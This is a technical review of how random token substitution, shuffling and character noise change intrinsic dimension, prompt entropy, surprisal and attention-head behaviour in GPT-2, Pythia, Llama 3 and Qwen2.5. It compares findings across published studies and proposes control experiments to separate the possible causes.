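Near-copies could plausibly explain why character noise had the opposite effect in GPT-2. The tokenizer breaks garbled words into short fragments, and the same few fragments recur. If 128 tokens were drawn uniformly at random from 100 fragments, only about 72 distinct tokens would appear, compared with nearly 128 if they were drawn from GPT-2's full vocabulary. Garbling would therefore create more near-copies and random substitution would remove them, which matches the direction of both changes.

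The pattern doesn't fully carry over to Qwen2.5. Chan and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 with two small Qwen2.5 models at a rate of 30%, and character noise and typing errors produced larger early-layer increases in Qwen2.5. The two families use different tokenizers, and nobody has counted the repeated fragments in each, so the explanation is untested even for GPT-2.

Replacing words with synonyms changed intrinsic dimension comparatively little. This result doesn't show whether intrinsic dimension depends on meaning or only on repetition, because the substitution preserved much of both. The synonyms came from WordNet, a dictionary database of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Articles and most prepositions and pronouns have no entry there, so many of the most repeated words stayed in place.

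### Rare and undertrained tokens

Sampling uniformly from the vocabulary also fills a prompt with tokens that rarely appear in ordinary prose. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) found that 88% of GPT-2's vocabulary occurs at least once in the 100-million-token WikiText-103, compared with 68% of Pythia's and 34% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's. Nearly one in three random replacements in a Pythia prompt is therefore a token that never occurs in WikiText-103.

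The same corruption rate also introduces more rare tokens in some models than in others. At 30%, a 128-token prompt receives about 38 replacements. About 5 of them would be absent from WikiText in GPT-2, compared with about 25 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Yet Chan and colleagues found larger changes in intrinsic dimension in the GPT-2 models. This is weak evidence that rare tokens are not the main cause, because the model families differ in many other ways and a token missing from English Wikipedia may be common in code or in another language.

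An undertrained token is in the vocabulary but appeared so rarely in the training text that the model had little chance to learn its use. Quemy cites a detector by Land and Bartolo that confirmed 97 such tokens in GPT-2 and 36 in Pythia-6.9B by prompting the models. Uniform sampling would draw one of these tokens about once in every 520 replacements for GPT-2 and about once in every 1,400 for Pythia. At that rate, they could affect an average only if a single token could distort the whole measurement.

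At the embedding layer, one or two tokens can make TwoNN give a very high dimension. Some tokens have unusually short embeddings, which lie close to the origin. Two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart, but an embedding of almost zero length is only about 1 away from each of them. A few short embeddings can therefore become the nearest neighbours of nearly every other token, all at about the same distance. The ratio of each token's second-nearest-neighbour distance to its nearest-neighbour distance is then close to 1, which produces the high estimate.

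Quemy measured this effect on whole embedding tables, treating each token in the vocabulary as a point. For Pythia-410M, an estimator that uses five neighbours gave a dimension of 25. Removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings lowered the estimate to 9.5, and removing only the shortest 1% lowered it to 9.9. Putting back a random quarter of the removed embeddings raised it to 24. Rescaling all the embeddings to the same length, without removing any, gave 9.8.

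A random prompt is a small sample from the model's embedding table. In Pythia-410M, 278 of the 50,304 embeddings have less than half the median length, so a 512-token random prompt would contain 2.8 of them on average. Two are enough to be the two nearest neighbours of many other tokens at layer 0. If these short embeddings belong mostly to rare tokens, ordinary prose would seldom include any.

Short embeddings are still a poor explanation for the three published results. Prompt entropy weights each token by its squared length, so a short vector would tend to lower it slightly, but Skean and colleagues saw it rise. GPT-2 has no embeddings shorter than half the median, and the TwoNN estimate for its embedding table stayed at 11 when Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the embeddings. Quemy didn't include Llama 3. The problem would be most serious when measuring intrinsic dimension in Pythia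 with random tokens, which none of the three experiments did.

The distortion may also fade quickly with depth. Pythia rescales each hidden state before passing it to attention and the feed-forward network, so a short embedding can receive an update as large as any other token's. After that update is added, the hidden state may no longer be short. Quemy leaves tracking these tokens through the layers to later work.

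A short embedding isn't proof of poor training either. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, Quemy found that the shortest tenth of embeddings had moved as far from their initial values during training as the rest. In GPT-2, shorter embeddings tend to belong to frequent tokens. Anyone excluding undertrained tokens should therefore count how often each token occurs in the training data, if available, rather than rely on length alone.

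### Joining pieces of words

Skean and colleagues cite Lad and colleagues' detokenization hypothesis, under which the first layers turn raw tokens into basic representations of words. For example, the model has to combine the pieces of an uncommon word before it can use the word. This role may be another reason early layers are sensitive.

Random substitution directly interferes with layers that normally combine neighbouring tokens, because they would have to process combinations that did not appear in training. At p = 0.5, the example from Skean and colleagues contains the strings "persufors" and "Mayder129". In the second, the month "May" from the original sentence is joined to unrelated fragments.

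As evidence, Skean and colleagues report how their measures changed on ordinary text as Pythia trained. The measures for the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase, while those for the middle layers kept changing. This fits the hypothesis, but a layer could settle early whatever its function. The result also doesn't show how early layers respond to broken words.

In the Llama experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues replaced entire words and still found one of the widest gaps near layers 3 to 9, which suggests that an early-layer effect doesn't require broken words. In GPT-2, swapping whole words for random alphabetic tokens had a smaller effect than random token substitution. Broken words could add to the effect, but restricting the replacements to alphabetic tokens also excluded digits, punctuation and other odd vocabulary entries.

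### Better ways to choose the replacements

The choice of replacement tokens matters even when the number and position of the changes stay the same. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 text with either random tokens or tokens chosen by HotFlip in the same positions. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to search for replacements that make the text harder to predict. At a replacement rate of 30%, the HotFlip tokens raised intrinsic dimension more than the random ones did. HotFlip may select tokens that are rare as well as unexpected, so rarity could explain some of the difference.

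An experimenter could separate the possible causes with a few other replacement rules.

| Replacement rule | What it keeps | What could still cause a change |
|---|---|---|
| Draw tokens by their frequency in ordinary text | the usual mix of common and rare tokens | lost meaning, broken words, fewer repeated topic words |
| Give each distinct token one fixed substitute | the exact pattern of repetition | lost meaning, broken words, rarer tokens |
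| Exclude tokens that seldom occur in the training data | familiarity of individual tokens | lost meaning, broken words, more variety |
| Replace only whole words, with whole words of the same token length | word boundaries and prompt length | lost meaning, more variety, rarer words |

The easiest improvement is to draw replacement tokens in proportion to their frequency. The prompt would then contain many copies of "the" and "of" even at p = 1. Its entropy at layer 0 would probably still be somewhat higher than that of real prose, because an article about gold dollars repeats its subject words more often than a random draw would.

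An experimenter could give each distinct token a fixed substitute, as in a simple cipher, so that every "the" might become "quartz" and every "cat" might become "Oslo". If the embeddings are perpendicular and of equal length, this doesn't change prompt entropy at layer 0. The experimenter could also choose substitutes about as common as the tokens they replace. If entropy still rose in the early layers after both precautions, neither greater variety nor rarer tokens could easily explain it. The remaining causes would be broken words and the loss of meaning and grammar, and the whole-word rule in the last row could help to separate those.

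### Prompts made entirely of random tokens

Skean and colleagues also gave Pythia-410M prompts made only of random tokens. Raw prompt entropy rose with prompt length, as it would without a model. They report that normalised entropy also grew, but more slowly. It should stay almost constant for vectors in random directions, so this growth needs another explanation.

A long first vector could provide one. Each token added to the prompt increases the total squared length, so the first vector's share falls. The table gives prompt entropy divided by ln T for a prompt of T perpendicular vectors, where all but the first have length 1.

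| Length of first vector | T = 64 | T = 256 | T = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

When the first vector is long, normalised entropy rises with prompt length, but more slowly than the number of tokens. Every token in the table carries the same amount of information. If the long first vector causes the growth, the growth should be strongest in the layers with a massive activation and disappear once every vector is rescaled to the same length.

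The training experiment ran random 512-token prompts through versions of Pythia saved during training. At the start of training, prompt entropy was about the same at every layer. As training went on, it fell more and more near the final layers, but on ordinary WikiText prompts the largest changes were in the middle layers.

Because the profile is flat at the start of training, the later compression probably comes from training rather than the network's basic structure. Pythia-410M also has a nearly flat profile on ordinary text before training, as Eliasof found with effective rank. An untrained model would therefore probably carry the extra entropy of a random prompt through all its layers with little change.

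The compression near the output seems to conflict with the Llama experiment, in which random words raised intrinsic dimension in late layers. The two results can both be true if the late hidden states share a large common component. In a nonsense prompt, the preceding tokens do little to predict the next one, so a trained model may produce similar predictions at every position. The final hidden states determine those predictions, so they could share a common component too. This would lower prompt entropy but leave intrinsic dimension unchanged, because adding the same vector to every point doesn't change the distances between them. Subtracting the mean hidden state before computing entropy would test this explanation.

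Pythia-410M's massive activation appears whatever the input, so random prompts should lower entropy in the middle layers too, but Skean and colleagues mention compression only near the final layers. In a 512-token prompt, a first vector ten times as long as the others would lower normalised entropy only to 0.91, which is easy to overlook on a plot, while one a hundred times as long would lower it to 0.08. Since Pythia's tokenizer adds no beginning-of-sequence token by default, the first token of these prompts is also random, and its vector may not grow as long as that of the first word in an ordinary text. Measuring the vector's length at each layer would show whether it does.

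## Why does shuffled text raise measured dimension in one study and lower it in another?

Replacing tokens at random changes both a prompt's words and its meaning, so it is hard to tell which change affected the hidden states. Shuffling changes only the order of the tokens, so new, missing or rarer words can't explain a change in the hidden states.

Shuffling text raised intrinsic dimension in a study by Viswanathan and colleagues, where each cloud contains all the tokens of one prompt. It lowered intrinsic dimension in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024), where each cloud contains only the last token of each of many texts. There is good evidence that the type of cloud determines the direction of the effect, but it is less certain why shuffling affects each type as it does.

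### All the tokens of one prompt

Viswanathan and colleagues averaged their dimension estimates over 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens in Llama 3 8B. The estimates peaked in the early to middle layers for both intact and fully shuffled prompts, and the peak was higher for shuffled prompts. They shuffled only one prompt at all six levels, and its peak rose with the level of shuffling. They plot the increase but don't give a number for it.

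Shuffling changed the measured dimension in the same direction in Llama, Mistral and Pythia for six randomly chosen prompts, each averaged over 20 shuffles. In Llama, the direction was also the same with all three estimators tested. All three estimate dimension from nearby points, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk of GRIDE, but it doesn't rule out a weakness they share.

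Fully shuffling the 50 prompts lowered their BLEU score from 1.00 to 0.03 but lowered BERTScore, a second similarity score, only from 1.00 to 0.76. BERTScore uses another language model to match each token with the most similar token in the other text, and every word still has a counterpart after shuffling.

BERTScore fell by 0.10 at the first level, where shuffling breaks only three joins between blocks. This may be because the usual BERTScore model truncates text at about 512 tokens. After four blocks are shuffled at random, the first half of the prompt contains the same two blocks as before only one time in six, so BERTScore may overstate the damage at mild levels.

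### The last tokens of many texts

Cheng and colleagues (ICLR 2025) took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of Bookcorpus (novels), Pile-10K and WikiText-103. They kept only the last token's hidden state, because the causal mask makes it the only one that can depend on the whole sequence. Each point cloud contained 10,000 of these hidden states.

Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimension on ordinary text in all five models they tested. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT 6.7B, where it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the peak on WikiText with TwoNN. When Cheng and colleagues used shuffled text, the dimension stayed low at every layer.

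They conclude that the peak reflects meaningful language processing. The peak grew as Pythia was trained. In the peak layers of the models they probed, small classifiers were at or near their best at detecting swapped or out-of-place words, but had become worse at recovering a sentence's length. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, an earlier peak went with better next-token prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between onset and surprisal). A higher peak also tended to go with better prediction, but the evidence was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09).

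Unlike the shuffle applied to single prompts, theirs randomised the order of tokens across the whole corpus before cutting it into sequences, so the 20 tokens in a shuffled sequence can come from 20 different documents. This amounts to drawing random tokens at their corpus-wide frequencies, and it scatters the words of a passage about cooking across many sequences.

| | Viswanathan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
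|---|---|---|
| One point | one token of a prompt | the last token of one text |
| Points per cloud | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| Scope of the shuffle | within each prompt | across the whole corpus |
| Neighbours compared by GRIDE | 4th and 2nd | often 64th and 32nd |
| Models in the shuffling test | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B | the same three, plus OPT 6.7B and OLMo 7B |
| Peak after shuffling | higher | much lower |

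### Does the type of cloud explain the difference?

Viswanathan and colleagues checked this by building both kinds of cloud in Llama from the same collection of prompts. Shuffling made the peak less prominent in the last-token cloud and more prominent in a cloud of all the tokens from one prompt, so a difference in models or corpora can't be the whole explanation. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because they shuffled only 20 tokens of each prompt for the last-token cloud but all 1,024 for the single-prompt cloud.

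*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the last-token result. The study used 17-word sentences generated from a fixed template, with 50 possible words for each slot, such as a job or an animal. Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered the intrinsic dimension of clouds of 10,000 last-token representations in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Every sentence kept its own words, so the fall doesn't require a corpus-wide shuffle.

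Neighbourhood size is also an unlikely cause. Cheng and colleagues chose it separately for intact and shuffled text. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, it was larger for shuffled text in six, smaller in six and the same in three. It was the same for OPT and Pythia on Bookcorpus, where the intact peak was still higher. Lee and colleagues found the fall with TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours. Text length doesn't seem to matter much either, since Cheng and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the Pile experiments on Pythia and OPT with 128-token sequences.

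The choice of measure matters. Lee and colleagues also counted how many straight directions they needed to capture 99% of the variance in the last-token cloud, and shuffling raised that number. The same cloud can produce both results if sentences with the same last word form a cluster, because the clusters together can spread out in many directions while each one varies in only a few.

Part of the rise in straight directions may come from the template. Every intact sentence ends with one of 50 job nouns, but a shuffled one can end with any of its words. The last tokens of the shuffled sentences were therefore more varied even before the model processed them, unless a full stop followed every sentence.

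### An invented example

Suppose a hidden state in a middle layer records five things, each as one number: the current word, the previous word, and the text's subject, tone and historical period. Suppose also that in intact text the current word completely determines the previous one. That is an exaggeration, but grammar and set phrases do link neighbouring words.

All the tokens in an intact recipe share a subject, tone and period, so their hidden states differ only by word and form a one-dimensional cloud. Shuffling lets the previous word vary independently of the current one, which adds a second dimension.

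A study could also take the last token from each of a thousand intact texts. The texts differ in subject, tone, period and last words, and each difference adds to the measured dimension. If the model can no longer infer the subject, tone or period after shuffling, only the last words still vary, and the dimension falls.

| What the hidden state records | One intact text | One shuffled text | Many intact texts | Many shuffled texts |
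|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current word | varies | varies | varies | varies |
| Previous word | follows from the current word | varies | follows from the current word | varies |
| Subject | same for all tokens | lost | varies | lost |
| Tone | same for all tokens | lost | varies | lost |
| Period | same for all tokens | lost | varies | lost |
| **Dimension** | **1** | **2** | **4** | **2** |

In both studies, shuffling removes information about the text as a whole from each hidden state and makes the previous word unpredictable. Losing the information about the whole text lowers the dimension only in the last-token cloud, because the tokens within a single text all shared that information.

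In this example, both kinds of cloud have the same dimension after shuffling. Real clouds probably wouldn't match exactly, because a shuffled recipe still contains words like "flour" and "oven", from which a model could probably still identify the subject.

### Evidence for the two halves of the explanation

The last-token half has fairly good support. Lee and colleagues varied how many independent choices went into each sentence, from 12 down to 3, by tying neighbouring slots together. Sentences with more independent choices gave a higher intrinsic dimension. In shuffled sentences, this difference became small around training step 1,000, when the models' scores on language tasks also began to rise. This fits the idea that the last token carries many features of a text only when the model can make sense of it.

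The single-prompt half of the explanation is mostly interpretation. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that tokens in an intact prompt share meaning, and that shared meaning lowers dimension. For the second claim they cite *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio, 2024), which measured something different.

Acevedo and colleagues treated each whole text as one point, made up of the hidden states of all its tokens, and kept only the sign of each value. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, the dimension of these points grew more slowly than the length of the text, which suggests that later tokens added less and less independent information. When they joined 150 tokens from one text to 150 from another, this slowdown stopped at the join.

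That is evidence that the tokens in a text depend on one another, but it doesn't show how many directions the tokens of one prompt vary in. There was also no shuffling. GRIDE, the estimator behind Viswanathan and colleagues' main results, also failed to detect the join.

Viswanathan and colleagues' explanation is also inconsistent. In the main text, they say that last tokens from different prompts have a high dimension because they share little meaning, but in an appendix they say that shuffling lowers the dimension because the last tokens then share even less. The two statements can't both follow from one rule about shared meaning. The invented example avoids the contradiction by counting the features that vary from point to point.

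A simpler cause could contribute to the single-prompt result. Suppose a two-token name appears ten times in a 1,024-token prompt, and neither token appears anywhere else. In the intact text, the second token always follows the first, so its ten copies probably have similar hidden states in the early layers. Such near-duplicates lower the estimated dimension. After a full shuffle, the second token would directly follow the first only about 0.1 times on average. The copies would then have different neighbours and their hidden states could become less similar, which would raise the estimated dimension even if the model understood nothing. The prompt that Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled at all six levels is a scientific preprint, a kind of text that tends to repeat its terms and notation.

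An experimenter could test for this by recomputing the dimension using only tokens that occur once in the prompt. Shuffling doesn't change which tokens those are. If the rise disappeared, repeated phrases would be the more likely explanation.

Another test would build clouds from the same set of hidden states but vary the number of prompts they draw on. One cloud could contain 1,024 tokens from a single prompt, another 32 tokens from each of 32 prompts, and a third one token from each of 1,024 prompts. If the explanation is right, shuffling should raise the dimension of the first cloud and lower that of the third, with the effect changing sign in between. Neither test appears in these studies.

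### Are there really 10 dimensions in one cloud and 40 in the other?

Viswanathan and colleagues put the typical dimension at around 10 for the tokens of one prompt and around 40 for last tokens. Cheng and colleagues say only that their values are of order 10, compared with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. These descriptions are compatible if "order 10" means in the tens.

Neither number is a literal count of independent features. In the template sentences, adding 9 independent choices, from 3 to 12, raised the estimate by about 25.

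Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue more generally, in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, that TwoNN and GRIDE estimates don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms. They prove that a layer can't increase the true dimension of its input if it stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor, and they argue that almost all network layers meet this condition. Yet the estimates usually rise in the early layers, including in Llama, Mistral and Pythia.

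Dimension estimates for language models describe how the distances between neighbouring hidden states are distributed at a chosen scale, not dimension in the strict mathematical sense. A finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length allow only finitely many prompts, and therefore finitely many hidden states. By the strict definition, a finite set of points has dimension zero, whether the text is intact or shuffled.

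That distribution depends on the number of points, because nearest-neighbour estimators need far more points to detect a high dimension. Some of the gap between 10 and 40 may therefore come from comparing clouds of 1,024 points with clouds of 10,000. The effect of shuffling is easier to trust than the size of that gap, because each study used the same number of points for intact and shuffled text.

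## Is the breakdown gradual or sudden?

On average, language models respond gradually to random corruption, and much of the change often comes at low corruption rates. This average can fall smoothly even if each prompt fails all at once, so it doesn't show that individual prompts fail gradually.

### What counts as graceful

Measures with different units are easier to compare after rescaling. If m(p) is the value of a measure at corruption rate p, its normalised response is

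R(p) = (m(p) − m(0)) / (m(1) − m(0))

R is 0 for clean text and 1 for complete corruption. In a proportional response, R equals the corruption rate p. In an early-saturating response, R rises quickly and then levels off. In a threshold response, R stays near 0 up to some value of p and then jumps.

A steep rise at low p could still be gradual. To distinguish a gradual rise from a jump, an experimenter would have to corrupt a prompt one token at a time, keep the earlier replacements in place, and record R after each step. The model degrades gracefully on that prompt, as measured by R, if no single replacement accounts for a large share of the total change. In a 100-token prompt, each replacement would account for 1% of the change if the response were proportional, while a single replacement would account for all of it if the response were a pure threshold.

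The shape of R also depends on the scale of the measure. Suppose one token replaces half of the tokens in a prompt of 100 distinct tokens with perpendicular embeddings. At layer 0, R is then 0.42 for prompt entropy and 0.87 for the exponential of prompt entropy. The vectors are the same in both cases, but R looks roughly proportional to the amount of repetition for entropy and saturates early for its exponential. A claim of graceful degradation is therefore incomplete without the measure and its scale.

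### Why damage may level off early

If a model relies on short spans of text, such as set phrases, replacing one token can spoil the whole span. A span of n tokens stays intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so only 12.5% of three-token spans stay intact at p = 0.5. A measure that depended only on the share of intact spans would have the response R(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Corruption rate | Single tokens replaced | Three-token spans damaged | Five-token spans damaged |
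|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 97% |

Damage to three-word spans could explain why intrinsic dimension in Llama 3 8B levelled off once 40% to 60% of words were random, since the share of damaged spans rises from 78% to 94% over that range. But a measure can also level off because it is nearing its maximum.

An experimenter could test whether intact spans matter by replacing tokens in blocks. If a long prompt is divided into blocks of ten tokens and each block has a 50% chance of being replaced, about 45% of three-token spans survive. Scattered replacement changes the same number of tokens on average but leaves only 12.5% of those spans intact. A much weaker response to block replacement would be evidence that intact spans matter.

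The same arithmetic applies to letters within words. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, corrupted text at 13 levels from 0 to 50%, either by deleting whole words or by replacing characters. They tested 18 language models and nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector. For the embedding models, they measured how well the similarity between two vectors matched human ratings of how similar the sentences were. They fitted the score, relative to its clean value, with

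A e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

where ε is the share of words or characters corrupted, k is the rate of decay and A is the part of the score that corruption can remove.

When words were deleted, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine embedding models. The models kept 87% to 89% of their clean score with 10% of words deleted and 63% to 65% with 30% deleted, so the loss was close to proportional. When characters were replaced, k was between 5.7 and 8.7, about four to six times as high. An English word has about five letters, so a ratio of roughly this size is expected if one wrong letter does as much damage as a missing word.

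The fits for character noise are approximate. Tao and colleagues report that A is close to 1, so a k of 8.7 implies that 42% of the score remains at a noise rate of 10%, but no model fell below 51%.

For the language models, the effect of corruption was measured by how far it moved the next-token probabilities, using a distance that can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. At 10% character noise, the distance was already between 0.24 and 0.36, or 35% to 52% of the maximum, so the response saturates early. However, some of the fitted curves level off above the maximum, as high as 0.75. To calculate R, an experimenter should therefore measure the response at p = 1 rather than extrapolate to it.

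Tao and colleagues also tested whether the damage starts slowly, by replacing kε in the exponential with (kε)^β. A β above 1 means that the first few corruptions do less damage than a plain exponential predicts. The estimate was 0.96 for characters, which is compatible with 1, and 1.18 for words. The estimate for words therefore implies that the first deletions do disproportionately little damage, although they interpret it as the opposite. The evidence is also weaker than they suggest, because their 95% interval for words, 1.03 to 1.33, would normally go with a p-value of about 0.02, not the reported value below 0.0001.

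### How an average can hide sudden failures

Suppose each of 100 prompts has its own threshold value of p at which R jumps from 0 to 1. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 10 prompts have flipped at p = 0.1, 50 at p = 0.5 and 90 at p = 0.9, so the average R rises in a straight line. If most of the thresholds were low, the average would rise quickly at low p and then level off. Any smoothly rising average could therefore come from prompts that each fail suddenly.

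The spread between prompts can help distinguish whether each prompt breaks down suddenly or gradually. At p = 0.5, half of the prompts in this example are at 0 and half are at 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. If every prompt had responded in proportion to p, they would all be at 0.5 and the standard deviation would be 0.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found two groups of this kind in a small 10-layer transformer without feed-forward networks, trained to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. After training, they replaced some of the numbers with zeros, always leaving the last one intact. Accuracy was 99.9% on clean sequences, 95% with 10% of the numbers replaced, 67% with 30% and 23% with 50%. The decline steepened as more numbers were replaced, so average accuracy has a mild threshold.

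They also compared the final token's hidden state in the clean and corrupted versions of each sequence. When the model still answered correctly, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.95 at every layer. When it failed, the similarity fell gradually to about 0.40 by the last layer. If those two values held at every corruption rate, the average similarity in the last layer would be 0.92, 0.77 and 0.52 at the three rates. The average would fall smoothly even if no single sequence had a similarity near 0.52.

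Even among sequences with the same corruption rate, a correctly answered one had a higher similarity than a failed one in about 80% to 95% of pairs, depending on the layer and the type of corruption. But Garg and Beck didn't corrupt a single sequence step by step, so they can't show that the hidden state jumps from one group to the other. The groups were also less distinct in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, correct and failed prompts often had similar cosines.

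Garg and Beck also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing for a jump. They moved the final token's hidden state from its clean value towards its corrupted value in four equal steps, and compared the change in the model's output with a straight-line prediction. In pretrained models, the prediction error was about twice as large for failed prompts as for correct ones after the first step, and about four times as large after the last. They attribute the growing ratio to curvature. Simple quadratic curvature would make both errors grow by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged, so the failed prompts must involve a more complicated change. Because the published errors have no sign, this change could be either a jump or a levelling-off.

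### Two groups of medical prompts

Prompts can fall into two groups without being corrupted. Skean and colleagues found two clusters of prompt entropy when they ran clean medical prompts through Pythia and Llama 3, but no such split in Mamba.

They tested and rejected three explanations for the split. Prompt length did not correlate significantly with it. They read prompts from both groups and found no consistent difference in difficulty or medical terminology. Finally, they searched the Pile for articles that also appeared in the medical dataset, in case the models had seen some of the prompts during training. The identical articles they found were evenly distributed between the groups.

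The checks on length and training data are more convincing than reading the prompts, which could easily miss a difference in punctuation or layout. Such a difference might matter because full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations. In the earlier example of 100 perpendicular vectors, giving one vector a length of 100 lowers entropy to 0.10, while giving two vectors that length lowers it only to 0.74. Prompts with one massive activation could therefore form a separate peak from prompts with two. Measuring the length of each hidden state would test this.

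The published example of a medical prompt begins with a general instruction to the chatbot. If all the prompts share that opening, the opening tokens have identical hidden states in every prompt because of the causal mask, so the difference between the groups must come from later tokens.

### What changes in GPT-2 as corruption increases

Chan and colleagues measured GPT-2's outputs, surprisal, hidden states and attention heads under six kinds of text corruption. They scored output divergence as the number of edits needed to turn the model's output for the corrupted text into its output for the clean text, divided by the length of the longer output. For shuffling, they permuted the tokens in one continuous window covering 5%, 30% or 50% of the text. Clean text had a surprisal of 3.92.

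| Corruption | Output divergence at 5% / 30% / 50% | Surprisal at 5% / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 / 0.88 / 0.93 | 6.10 / 7.21 / 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 / 0.80 / 0.85 | 5.91 / 7.19 / 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 / 0.58 / 0.67 | 4.81 / 8.57 / 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.21 / 0.57 / 0.66 | 4.67 / 7.38 / 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 / 0.42 / 0.54 | 4.21 / 5.43 / 6.07 |
| Shuffling | 0.11 / 0.39 / 0.51 | 4.37 / 6.02 / 6.93 |

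Output divergence saturates early for every kind of corruption. For random characters, the divergence score at a 5% corruption rate is already 58% of the score at 50%. Shuffling has the smallest effect on outputs, perhaps partly because it damages one window and leaves nearly all the spans outside it intact.

Output divergence varied little between passages, which is evidence against whole passages failing suddenly, at least under random tokens. At 30%, it had a mean of 0.577 and a standard deviation of 0.060. If every passage had either stayed unchanged or changed fully, with fully changed passages scoring at least 0.669 (the average at 50%), the standard deviation would have been at least 0.23. Each score pools many output tokens, so individual tokens could still have changed suddenly.

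Random tokens and random words had almost the same effect on outputs but very different effects on surprisal, partly because random tokens are hard to predict, with an average surprisal of at least 10.82. If the score covers the corrupted text, as its size suggests, the random tokens' own surprisal accounts for at least 39% of the rise at a 5% corruption rate and at least 55% at a 50% rate. The model's difficulty predicting the surviving tokens accounts for at most the rest.

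For characters and typos, surprisal falls as corruption increases from 30% to 50%. Output divergence keeps rising, so the model has probably not recovered. Heavily garbled text consists largely of the same few short fragments, which makes the next one easier to guess. Because surprisal rises and then falls, it doesn't fit any of the three shapes.

In GPT-2, tokens chosen by HotFlip raised surprisal to 5.38 at a rate of 5% and 11.03 at 30%, compared with 4.81 and 8.52 for random tokens in the same positions. HotFlip also had a larger effect than random tokens on outputs and surprisal in all five other models tested. A prompt that seems to have a threshold at some value of p might therefore just have received an unusually damaging token at that point.

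Random tokens raised surprisal less in the GPT-2 models than in two Qwen2.5 models, with a gap of about 1.3 at a rate of 50%. Qwen2.5's vocabulary is roughly three times as large, which makes uniformly drawn tokens harder to predict and could account for about 0.55 of that gap. Shuffling raised surprisal slightly more in GPT-2, so neither family was consistently more robust.

### Hidden states and shifted tokens

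Chan and colleagues used CKA to compare clean and corrupted hidden states, after removing the five dimensions that varied most so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate. Similarity generally fell as the corruption rate rose. It was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffling. They show the values as a heat map without listing them.

They warn that changed token boundaries spoil some of these comparisons. CKA matches tokens by position, so the tenth token of the clean text is compared with the tenth token of the corrupted text. If a typo splits one token into two, every later token shifts by one position and CKA pairs unrelated tokens. Cutting both versions to 128 tokens makes the tables the same size but doesn't realign the tokens.

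With character noise, the problem affects nearly the whole passage even at the lowest rate. If 5% of characters change, the first change comes on average at the 20th character, or around the fifth token. Tao and colleagues found that changing one character typically alters about three tokens. CKA would therefore be low even if the model had corrected every typo. Word and synonym replacement can shift tokens too. Only random tokens and shuffling always preserve the number of tokens, and shuffling still moves tokens within its window.

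### Attention heads

Chan and colleagues gave each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads four scores. The previous-token score measures how much a head attends to the token just before the current one. The duplicate score measures attention to an earlier copy of the current token, and the induction score measures attention to the token that followed that copy. The copying score measures how often a head raises the probability that the token it attends to comes next.

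They then measured how much more widely each head spread its attention when 30% of the text was corrupted. The table gives the rank correlation between this change and each score. A positive value means that attention spread tended to increase more in heads with higher scores.

| Corruption | Induction score | Duplicate score | Copying score | Previous-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.67 |
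| Random tokens | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.13 | −0.47 |
| Random words | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.25 | −0.36 |
| Synonyms | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Random characters | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.22 |

Corruption breaks the repeated patterns that induction heads rely on, so it makes sense that their attention became less focused. However, this change varied a lot from layer to layer, and a change in a head's attention doesn't show that the head caused the output to change.

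Chan and colleagues tested the heads' effects more directly by running the corrupted text and replacing one head's output with its output on the clean text. They did this only for random tokens and shuffling, where positions match those in the clean text. Restoring heads with high copying scores tended to help most. Copying scores had a correlation with the recovery in surprisal of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling, while the other three scores had correlations between −0.15 and 0.25. A copying head that attends to a random token would promote that token, which may be why restoring its clean output helps. The link between copying and recovery remained after they accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights, but some heads may have more influence on everything.

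### Which level fails first?

We can't tell from the data whether hidden states, attention heads or outputs fail first as the corruption rate rises. Chan and colleagues tested the heads only at 30% corruption, and they published no numbers for their CKA results that could be compared with the output scores. They also report no measurements between 0 and 5%, where output divergence changes fastest.

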